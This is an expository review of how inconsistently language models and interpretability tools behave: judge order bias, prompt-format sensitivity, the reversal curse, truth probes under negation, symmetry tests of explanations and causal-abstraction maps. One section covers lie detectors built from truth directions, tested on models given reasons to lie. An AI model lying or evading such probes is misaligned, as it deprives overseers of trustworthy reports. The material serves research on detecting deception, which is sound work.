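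Models appear less consistent when we count their contradictions. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself after a swap on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models judged responses containing advertisements. Their average error rate after a swap was 31.4%, and the best judge's was 24.4%.

Some judges strongly prefer one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. Across both orders, Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these comparisons and whichever came first in one. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict in only 142 comparisons, and its choices were more evenly divided between the two positions.

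Most contradictions may come from comparing closely matched options. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), judges compared texts that people had already ranked, for example by how easily students could understand them. The judges mostly contradicted themselves on texts with similar human ranks. How often a judge contradicted itself also poorly predicted how well its final ranking matched the human one.

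Changes in the ranking of closely matched answers still matter if someone uses only the top-ranked one. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines judges that score each answer against a rubric, and compares a fixed order of the rubric's items with a balanced set of orders. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, the top-ranked answer differed between the two in 21 to 38% of cases.

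### Format and wording

Changing the punctuation or spacing of a prompt can also change a model's accuracy, though it should matter even less than changing the order of options. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that vary a prompt's punctuation, spacing, capitals and numbering but keep its content the same. They used these rules to sample ten formats for each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for Llama 2 13B. These gaps are lower bounds, because testing more formats could widen them but not narrow them.

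The format also affected which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points with a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't make a comparison fair.

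Some of the difference in accuracy between formats can come from scoring, because a model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which covers 140,000 outputs from four models, attributes much of the difference to these scoring failures. But they can't explain the main results of Sclar and colleagues, who compared the probabilities of the valid answers and so didn't have to read any output.

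Newer models are still sensitive to how a question is presented. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that accuracy can shift by 30 points when only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt changes. In *Brittlebench* (2026), changing words or adding context lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores about as much as those of open-weight models, although padding the prompt did little harm. The paper also notes that a paraphrase written by a language model may be easier to understand than the original, in which case the two questions aren't quite equivalent.

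Some rewordings change the logical form of a question. Someone who would not "allow" something should be willing to "forbid" it. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), switching between these two words had an effect of 60.4 on Llama 2 7B's answers, compared with 24.9 for reversing the response options. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar result in mathematics, where phrasing equivalent questions with "more" or "less" steers models towards the word used.

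### "A is B" and "B is A"

If Daphne Barrington is the director of a film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one direction can recall it in the other. They invented people and descriptions so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts in each direction, with 30 paraphrases of each.

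| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When given a description it had seen only after the name, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not learned even a weak version of the reversed fact. Larger models, more data and extra examples of facts in both orders didn't help.

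The training objective helps explain this. A language model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" raises the probability of the description given the name, but nothing in the objective directly rewards raising the probability of the name given the description. The models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure was in recall and doesn't show that they didn't understand that "is" works both ways.

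Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent in those pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and GPT-4 may have avoided some questions about private individuals. But the first Llama models, which were not trained to refuse questions, showed the same gap.

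How a model is trained affects how well it handles reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns to fill gaps in a text, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text reversed, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversal tasks. All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how large the effect is in 2026 models.

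### Looking for truth with negation

A model that has learned to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, so its answers don't always reflect what it has learned. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed using negation to find the truth in a model's activations. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and they argued that few other features of a text behave this way.

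Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first text's activation and the average "No" activation from the second's, to remove the difference due to the final word. A linear probe, followed by a function that squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1, gives each text a probability p of being true. Training uses no labels. It minimises the average over all questions of

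[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.9, which give both answers a high probability, have a loss of 1.45.

On ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much between prompts as that of the models' own answers. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%.

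### Why consistency is not enough

The CCS loss has an unwanted symmetry. If we exchange p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) for any one question, both terms of the loss stay the same, but the predicted answer flips between yes and no. We can do this for any set of questions, so 1,000 questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers with the same loss, and we can't use the loss to tell which set is true.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves this in a general form. The proof works for any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions an animal. If p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the loss is zero because the two values always sum to one and one of them is always zero.

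The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature, or that training would find it, so the researchers tested CCS on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead detected the added word perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

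Simpler methods that find the main direction of variation, without requiring consistency, gave similar results to CCS. This suggests that CCS worked on the original data because truth was the most prominent difference left between the paired texts, not because truth is the only thing that flips under negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes fixing CCS by first removing other prominent features, which helps only with features the procedure detects.

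*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) applied CCS to plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On LLaMA 30B, the probes reached a low loss but an accuracy of only 50 to 57%. Accuracy can't fall below 50%, because CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true" and researchers report the better option. The last-layer probe had learned to detect negation, giving an average of 0.968 to statements without "not" and 0.035 to statements with it.

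Subtracting the group averages should have prevented this. With a linear probe, the subtraction gives both groups the same average score before squeezing. But the probes in the reported results had a hidden layer, so they could use other differences between the groups.

### The direction that turns round

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested ordinary probes trained with labels. Those trained on statements without negation were 81 to 83% accurate on new scientific facts but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated ones. A probe that had merely failed to generalise would score about 50%. These scored lower, so something in the activations had partly reversed for negated statements.

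Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The other direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but turns round for negated ones, where it points towards the false statements. In effect, it follows whether the statement would be true without the "not".

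Going from false to true therefore moves an affirmative activation along t_G + t_P and a negated one along t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements reads the first of these directions. Its response to negated statements depends on the inner product

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the lengths are equal, it doesn't separate true negated statements from false ones.

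A probe trained on both kinds of statement can find t_G. Bürger and colleagues built a detector this way and tested it on Llama 3 8B in role-playing scenarios, some of which gave the model a reason to lie. The detector correctly classified 95% of the clear lies and clear truthful replies, compared with 79% for an ordinary probe trained on the same statements and 73% for CCS.

Later work indicates that the balance between the two directions depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones on six topics. The probes failed on all six in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. However, the researchers counted any result better than chance as a success.

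The balance between t_G and t_P also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that at layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%. Probes trained on affirmative statements in the early layers misclassified almost all negated ones, as the inner product predicts. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen, the shares were about equal. From the middle layers on, t_G dominated and the probes also worked on negated statements.

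Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for this model, so some of their failures may reflect the choice of layer. But that choice can't explain every failure of this kind, because Levinstein and Herrmann found reversed probes in the last layers of an older model. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple facts generalised poorly to statements requiring counting or multi-step arithmetic.

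Negation is now largely solved for simple facts. *Social Priors* (2026) used the method of Bürger and colleagues to find a general truth direction in Qwen3-32B that perfectly separated true statements from false ones, both affirmative and negated. Truth probes still fail under other changes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the eight probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The study, which Bürger also worked on, calls current probes "far from reliable". Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that it would remain difficult to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

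### When is it sound to average?

Inconsistent answers are also evidence about the model. If a judge changes its verdict when two answers swap places, it has no firm preference between them, and a tie describes this better than either verdict. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) cites a stronger argument by Brucks and Toubia that no prompt is neutral. On this view, the model has no true answer that is independent of the prompt's wording.

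People also respond to wording. Levinstein and Herrmann mention economists who defend this as reasonable, since the way someone words a question carries information. This defence works much better for "allow" and "forbid", which have different connotations, than for the radiator example, since a radiator gives off heat regardless of where that option appears in the list.

Averaging is sound for estimating a rate over many questions if each option appears equally often in each position. For example, *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test of social bias in which one option is always "unknown". The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95.3% of the time in the other two positions. Using a single arrangement instead of all three changed the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8% of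 the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and another answer when the order changed, so a claim about its answer to one of those questions would be unreliable even though the overall rate is reliable.

Averaging over the order of the options also does not remove clues in an option's content, because they move with the option. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal tests in which models can often pick the right option without seeing the question. Putting the right option in each of the four positions changed the models' scores by no more than 0.022, because they recognised it by its content.

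If two forms give very different results for a known reason, their average describes neither. GPT-3's accuracy of 96.7% in one direction and 0.1% in the other averages to 48.4%, which would suggest that it answers about half the questions correctly in either direction. The probes that scored 82.6% on plain statements and 40.8% on negated ones average 61.7%, which would suggest that they detect truth weakly on both, but they work on plain statements and tend to give reversed answers on negated ones.

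## How can a wrong assumption be detected, and can tools do without assumptions?

Comparing a model's answers to equivalent questions exposes inconsistencies that an average would hide. Researchers can test an analysis tool in much the same way, by making a change that doesn't affect the model and checking whether the tool's result stays the same, or by making a change that doesn't affect the tool's result and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

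### Does the explanation follow the input?

Suppose a network classifies heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal, and gives the same answer when the whole recording shifts in time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that a faithful explanation of this network must respect the same symmetry. A heat map that highlights the abnormal part of the recording should shift with it (equivariance). A list of the training examples that most influenced the answer should stay the same (invariance), as should a list of the concepts present in the recording.

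They propose a score for each property. Let e(x) be the explanation for an input x, let G be the set of the model's symmetries, and let s measure how similar two explanations are:

invariance score = average over g in G of s(e(g·x), e(x))

equivariance score = average over g in G of s(e(g·x), g·e(x))

For numerical explanations, s is cosine similarity. For lists of concepts, it is the share of entries that match. A perfect score is 1. Some of the models have more than 10³² symmetries, so the researchers estimate those averages from a random sample of 50.

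For example, suppose a model adds the two numbers in its input, so swapping them doesn't change the output. A tool scores each number by how far it lies above a baseline of (3, 0). The input (0, 5) gets scores of (−3, 5), and the swapped input (5, 0) gets (2, 0). An equivariant tool would give the swapped input (5, −3). The cosine similarity between (2, 0) and (5, −3) is 0.86 rather than 1, so the tool fails. With a baseline of (0, 0), which a swap doesn't change, the scores would be (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the tool would pass.

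Crabbé and van der Schaar tested explanations of classifiers for heartbeats, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, film reviews and images. On five of the seven datasets, the classifier was exactly invariant by design. For example, the film review classifier ignored word order. Any score below 1 on these five datasets therefore came from the explanation method.

Heat-map methods that use a random baseline often failed, for the reason given in the example. For one T-shirt image, such a method gave clearly different heat maps before and after a shift, although the network's predicted probability was identical. Methods that rank training examples by their effect on the model's loss always passed. Methods that use hidden activations, including concept detectors, passed only if the activations came from an invariant layer. Many layers of a convolutional network are only equivariant, so a concept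 detector trained on their activations can find a concept before a shift and miss it afterwards.

Averaging any explanation over all the symmetries makes it invariant, because applying one of the symmetries to the input only reorders the terms in the average. For concept detectors on two of the datasets, the invariance score rose steadily as the researchers averaged over more shifts, and it reached 1 when they included them all. With heat maps, one also has to shift each map back before averaging, or the highlighted area will smear across the picture.

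Their advice comes down to five guidelines:

- Give heat-map methods a baseline that the symmetries leave unchanged.
- Rank training examples by a method based on the loss, or else use activations from an invariant layer.
- Train concept detectors on invariant layers too.
- If an explanation still isn't invariant enough, average it over as many symmetries as necessary, but only if the model itself is invariant.
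- Don't assume that a method that passes on an exactly invariant model will pass on a nearly invariant one.

The last guideline matters most for language models, which rarely have exact symmetries of the input. On the two datasets where the classifier was only approximately invariant, the scores dropped substantially, especially for heat maps. During training, the predictions of one such classifier stayed almost invariant while its gradients lost their equivariance. The function 0.01·sin(1000x) shows how this can happen. Its value never changes by more than 0.02, however far we shift x, but its slope varies between −10 and 10. A gradient-based method can therefore give very different explanations of two almost identical predictions.

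A perfect score doesn't make an explanation right. These scores can show that a tool isn't invariant enough, but not that it is too invariant. A tool that returned the same list for every input would have an invariance score of 1, and a uniformly grey heat map would be perfectly equivariant under shifts. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so the score wouldn't change if a heat map became twice as strong everywhere.

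### Changing what the tool ignores

To find out whether a tool is too invariant, a researcher can run the test in reverse:

1. Work out from the tool's formula which changes leave its result the same. For a linear probe, these are movements at right angles to its weights. For cosine similarity, they are changes of length.
2. Choose the behaviour that the tool is supposed to explain, such as the tense of the next verb.
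3. Make one of these changes to the activations while the model runs, without adjusting the weights to compensate.
4. Measure whether that behaviour changes, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change that the tool does register.

The choice of which behaviour to measure matters because almost any large change to an activation affects something. If moving an activation at right angles to a probe for tense changes the topic of the text, the probe may still be right about tense, but if the move changes the tense, the probe has missed part of what the model uses. The change should also be one that could occur naturally, such as one taken from the activations for another text, because a network may respond strangely to activations it never normally has. If the behaviour stays the same, the assumption has passed only for the changes and texts tested.

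Roughly, Vardhan and Teja found that probes for parts of speech worked well without any information about the lengths of activations, but that changing those lengths damaged the model's grammar.

In other controls, researchers remove the structure that a tool appears to have found and repeat the analysis. They have used random rotations to check findings about special axes, untrained networks to check linear probes, and a stationary surrogate to check findings about position in a text. If the same structure still appears, the original result is not evidence for it.

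### One small network, three explanations

A researcher's assumptions can also come from the mathematics used to describe a network. One example is a dispute about small networks that learned to combine permutations. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. It receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, a left one and a right one, and must output the rearrangement that results from applying the right one and then the left one.

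*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) explained such networks through representation theory, which represents permutations as matrices, so that multiplying the matrices for two permutations gives the matrix for their combination. Every such representation can be broken down into basic ones called irreducible representations. On this account, the network turns its two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and outputs the permutation whose matrix matches the product. In one network trained on permutations of five objects, two irreducible representations explained 99.9% of the variance in the input embeddings but only 59% in the output scores.

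Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They plotted what the hidden units receive before the ReLU and noticed that each input contributed only a few distinct values, which depended on the coset the permutation belonged to. A coset is a set of related permutations, such as all those that move the object in place 5 to place 3.

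Suppose a unit helps to determine whether the object in place 5 will end up in place 1. The right permutation moves this object to some place k, and the left permutation then has to move it from place k to place 1. The unit adds two numbers, one for each permutation:

| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left permutation moves place k to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right permutation moves place 5 to place k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

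The numbers cancel only when both permutations have the same k, which is exactly when the object ends up in place 1. ReLU discards negative sums, so the network also needs a unit with the signs reversed. With five starting places and five final places, there are 25 such questions, and the answers identify the permutation.

This also explains why representation theory seemed to fit so well. The numbers in each row depend only on where one object goes, and they average zero. Any function with these two properties lies within one four-dimensional irreducible representation. That representation would therefore score perfectly as an explanation of a unit that merely looks up k, whether or not the network multiplies any matrices.

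Stander and colleagues tested their account by intervening on the network, but still wrote that even in a setting this simple it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed. The matrices of a representation can rearrange a finite set of vectors among themselves, much as turning a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. For permutations of five objects, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A permutation x contributes b·ρ(x)a to a hidden unit, where ρ(x) is its matrix, b is a vector from the set and a is a fixed vector. This equals the inner product of a with ρ(x⁻¹)b, which is always one of the five vectors, so the contribution can take only five values. The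 permutations x that give the same vector form a coset, so the contribution is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. It also lies within one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found.

The networks also learned a symmetry that the architecture didn't require. For inputs x and y, the score for a candidate answer z depends approximately only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Replacing x with gx, where g is another permutation, therefore gives the answer gz about the same score that z had before. Replacing y with yg does the same for zg, so the network is nearly equivariant in each input.

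### What the proof settled

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove how accurate a network is. Their program builds the idealised network that the explanation describes and calculates how far the right answer scores above the other answers. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is large enough to survive that difference, the real network must also be right. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, only a weak or useless one, because the difference would be large.

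Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations would also establish its accuracy, but it wouldn't explain anything. The program based on the new explanation was three times as fast, and it guaranteed accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The researchers couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation.

For those 45% of networks, the check shows that the structure is present and accounts for nearly all the correct answers. The patterns the two earlier groups reported are also in the weights, but neither group's description was complete enough to support a proof. The remaining networks are harder to judge, because a weak guarantee can come from a gap in the explanation or from rough estimates in the proof. It is also unclear how far the method scales beyond networks small enough to test on every input.

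### Defining interpretability by symmetry

Barbiero and colleagues, who want to define interpretability through symmetries, argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (January 2026) that existing definitions are too informal to test. They suggest four conditions:

- **Inference equivariance:** A person can translate the input into familiar terms and predict the answer, or let the model answer and translate the result. Both routes must lead to the same place.
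- **Information invariance:** A much shorter description of the input keeps everything relevant to the answer. Without one, checking every black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels would take 2¹⁰⁰ comparisons, or about 10³⁰.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** Translating a term doesn't change which things it applies to. "Black" can become "noir", but not "un".
- **Structural invariance:** The model computes its answer in a form that the person can reason about. Someone who thinks only in weighted sums can't follow a model that answers yes when exactly one of two conditions holds.

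These conditions exclude many methods. LIME and SHAP violate information invariance because they score the raw input. A decision tree that works on single pixels violates concept closure because a pixel isn't a human concept. Sparse autoencoders violate structural invariance because nothing restricts how the model gets from the latents to its output.

All but one of the conditions mention a particular user. Barbiero and colleagues use this to answer the objection that interpretability depends too much on the user to have a general definition. They reply that the same definition can apply to everyone, even if a model is interpretable to some users and not to others. But this also means the definition mainly concerns the match between a model and a person. A tool can share all of a network's symmetries and correctly describe a computation that no human could follow.

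Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, agree that symmetries are useful but object that the proposal doesn't connect violated symmetries to concrete failures. They also warn that favouring symmetries that suit people could create a streetlight effect, in which researchers look only where it is easy to see and miss structure that affects the model's behaviour. For example, OthelloGPT's representation of the board looked nonlinear as long as researchers described the pieces as "black" and "white".

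Joshi and colleagues would prefer researchers to state which descriptions fit their evidence equally well. For example, one can mix an autoencoder's hidden coordinates in any reversible way and have the decoder undo the mixing, without changing the reconstruction error. A low error therefore can't establish that one coordinate means "speech" and another "music", because a solution that blends the two may do equally well. Sparsity narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a single solution. Joshi and colleagues also checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That figure depends partly on how one reads words such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

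A later paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero and colleagues, June 2026), partly answers the objection about concrete failures. It reduces the four conditions to three and scores how badly a model violates each one. One condition is that a model's concepts should increase when a person's do. To test this, Barbiero and colleagues made increasingly red copies of an image of a handwritten digit and had three vision-language models compare them in pairs. All three often ranked the copies wrongly, and two, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes changed their answer when the two images swapped places.

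This failure matters in practice because researchers use such models to label concepts in training data. The score also led Barbiero and colleagues to a repair. They took the activations from Moondream2's image encoder, matched each test image to the nearest of a series of examples ordered by redness, and recovered the ranking perfectly. The encoder's activations contained the information, so the errors probably arose when the model turned it into an answer.

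Another condition is that the output should depend only on the stated concepts. The violation score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the output's change that lies in directions that leave the concepts unchanged. If the output is x₁ + x₂ and the only concept is x₁, the score is 0.5. When Qwen2.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, the score was above 0.8. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the next token was largely independent of the information in the written reasoning.

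A score like this needs a chance baseline. A few random directions in a high-dimensional space overlap very little, so unrelated concepts would also have a violation close to 1. With enough independent concepts, they would cover every direction and the violation would fall to zero. The gradients measure only tiny changes, so a high score can't show what would happen if someone replaced a whole step of the reasoning. People also still choose the concepts, so the worry about the streetlight remains.

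### Maps that can fit anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what goes wrong when a tool avoids assumptions by searching for any structure at all. The paper studies causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The algorithm has intermediate variables, such as whether two names appear in a certain order. The researcher looks for a part of the network's activations that corresponds to each variable, replaces that part with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

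To find the right part, the researcher trains an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. Some of these coordinates then stand for the variable. The choice of map is an assumption about how networks store information:

- Leaving the activations as they are assumes that separate neurons store separate variables.
- A rotation or reflection assumes that variables lie along straight directions.
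- A reversible neural network allows almost any curved arrangement.

Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map between network and algorithm, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. They also assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, and that every output is reachable from every layer. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

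The proof uses the map as a lookup table. Because each input has its own activations, a flexible enough map can convert them into the value the algorithm would have calculated for that input. After the researcher replaces that value, the reversed map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The result is a perfect score, even if the network never calculated the variable.

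A search over all rotations gives the same result however the activations are rotated beforehand. A search over all reversible maps gives the same result under any reversible re-encoding, so it can detect only whether the activations still distinguish the inputs. Removing every assumption therefore makes a tool so invariant that it can't recognise an algorithm.

The experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to say whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the intermediate variables are easiest to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

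The researchers also tested Pythia language models of four sizes on sentences like those about Mary and John. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model didn't begin to learn the task until about step 3,000.

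A linear map followed the model's own performance much more closely. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify the inference. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task.

Testing a map on new material helps show whether it is too flexible. The maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when those sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on inputs outside its training data. One algorithm in the matching task stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the nonlinear map wasn't powerful enough. Flexible maps don't fit everything in practice, but they fit enough that a high score means little without further tests.

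Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case. If there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear, a linear map is sensible. If not, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled rule for that. Researchers had the same argument about nonlinear probes and never settled it.

Others keep the linear restriction or tighten it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) recognizes that many alignment maps can connect the same network and algorithm, and allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too strict, and reports that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable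 nonlinearly. Even the known circular representations, such as that of the days of the week, lie in flat subspaces that a linear map can isolate. This is a reason to start with linear maps, though perhaps not a strong one, since researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

### Building in only the symmetry that is there

Researchers can also measure how closely a model follows a symmetry, then build only that much symmetry into the tool. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this with sparse autoencoders for image models. An ordinary sparse autoencoder tends to learn a separate latent for each orientation of a shape, just as it can split the days of the week among seven latents. An autoencoder that forced exact symmetry on the activations would avoid this splitting, but nobody knows in advance how closely a trained model follows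 the symmetry.

They made images with a simple shape in each quarter and rotated them in steps of 90 degrees. They then trained two small networks to compress and reconstruct the images, and looked for a single matrix M that describes what a quarter turn does to the activations. If ψ(x) is the activation for an upright image and g is a quarter turn, then

ψ(gᵖx) ≈ Mᵖψ(x)

for p quarter turns. If the network ignored rotation, M would be the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged. Training starts from this matrix and departs from it only as far as the activations require.

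The learned matrix predicted the rotated activations with an R² of 0.987. Assuming that rotation left the activations unchanged gave an R² of 0.05 for the convolutional network and 0.49 for the fully connected one. The networks were therefore far from invariant to rotation, but their activations changed in a very regular way.

Erdogan and Lucic then trained a sparse autoencoder to output the activation for the upright image, whatever the orientation of the input, and used M to rotate that output back to the input's orientation. The latents need to represent each shape only once, because M accounts for orientation. They compared this autoencoder with three ordinary ones: one with the same number of latents (2,048), one with 8,192, and one with the same two-layer encoder.

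The test was 180 yes-or-no questions about which shapes an image contained, where they were, and which way they faced. Probes on the new autoencoder's latents did best on whether a shape was present, in some cases beating probes on the original activations. They did worse on position and orientation, as we should expect from latents trained to ignore rotation. After M restored the orientation, probes on the new autoencoder's reconstructions beat probes on the two standard autoencoders' reconstructions for every kind of question. The ordinary autoencoder with a two-layer encoder caught up only when it could use 32 latents at a time, so the more powerful encoder accounts for some but not all of the advantage.

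The new autoencoder was worse by the usual standards, because ordinary ones generally reconstructed the activations better for a given level of sparsity. Someone who compared them on reconstruction error alone would have rejected the new one, even though its features were more useful for the probes.

Relying on one matrix is also an assumption, but the R² tests it directly. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) similarly measures when a linear description exists for other image transformations before relying on it. It also proves that a natural kind of map that treats each dimension separately can't reproduce a transformation that returns to its starting point when repeated, as a quarter turn does after four repetitions. For instance, if multiplying each coordinate by its own positive number changes an activation, repeating the multiplication can never restore it.

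So far, the evidence for adaptive autoencoders comes from artificial images, small networks and four rotations. The method also requires the researcher to know which image is upright and how far each of the others is rotated. That is easy when the researcher rotated the images, but much harder for a language model, where the relevant transformations of a text may be unknown.
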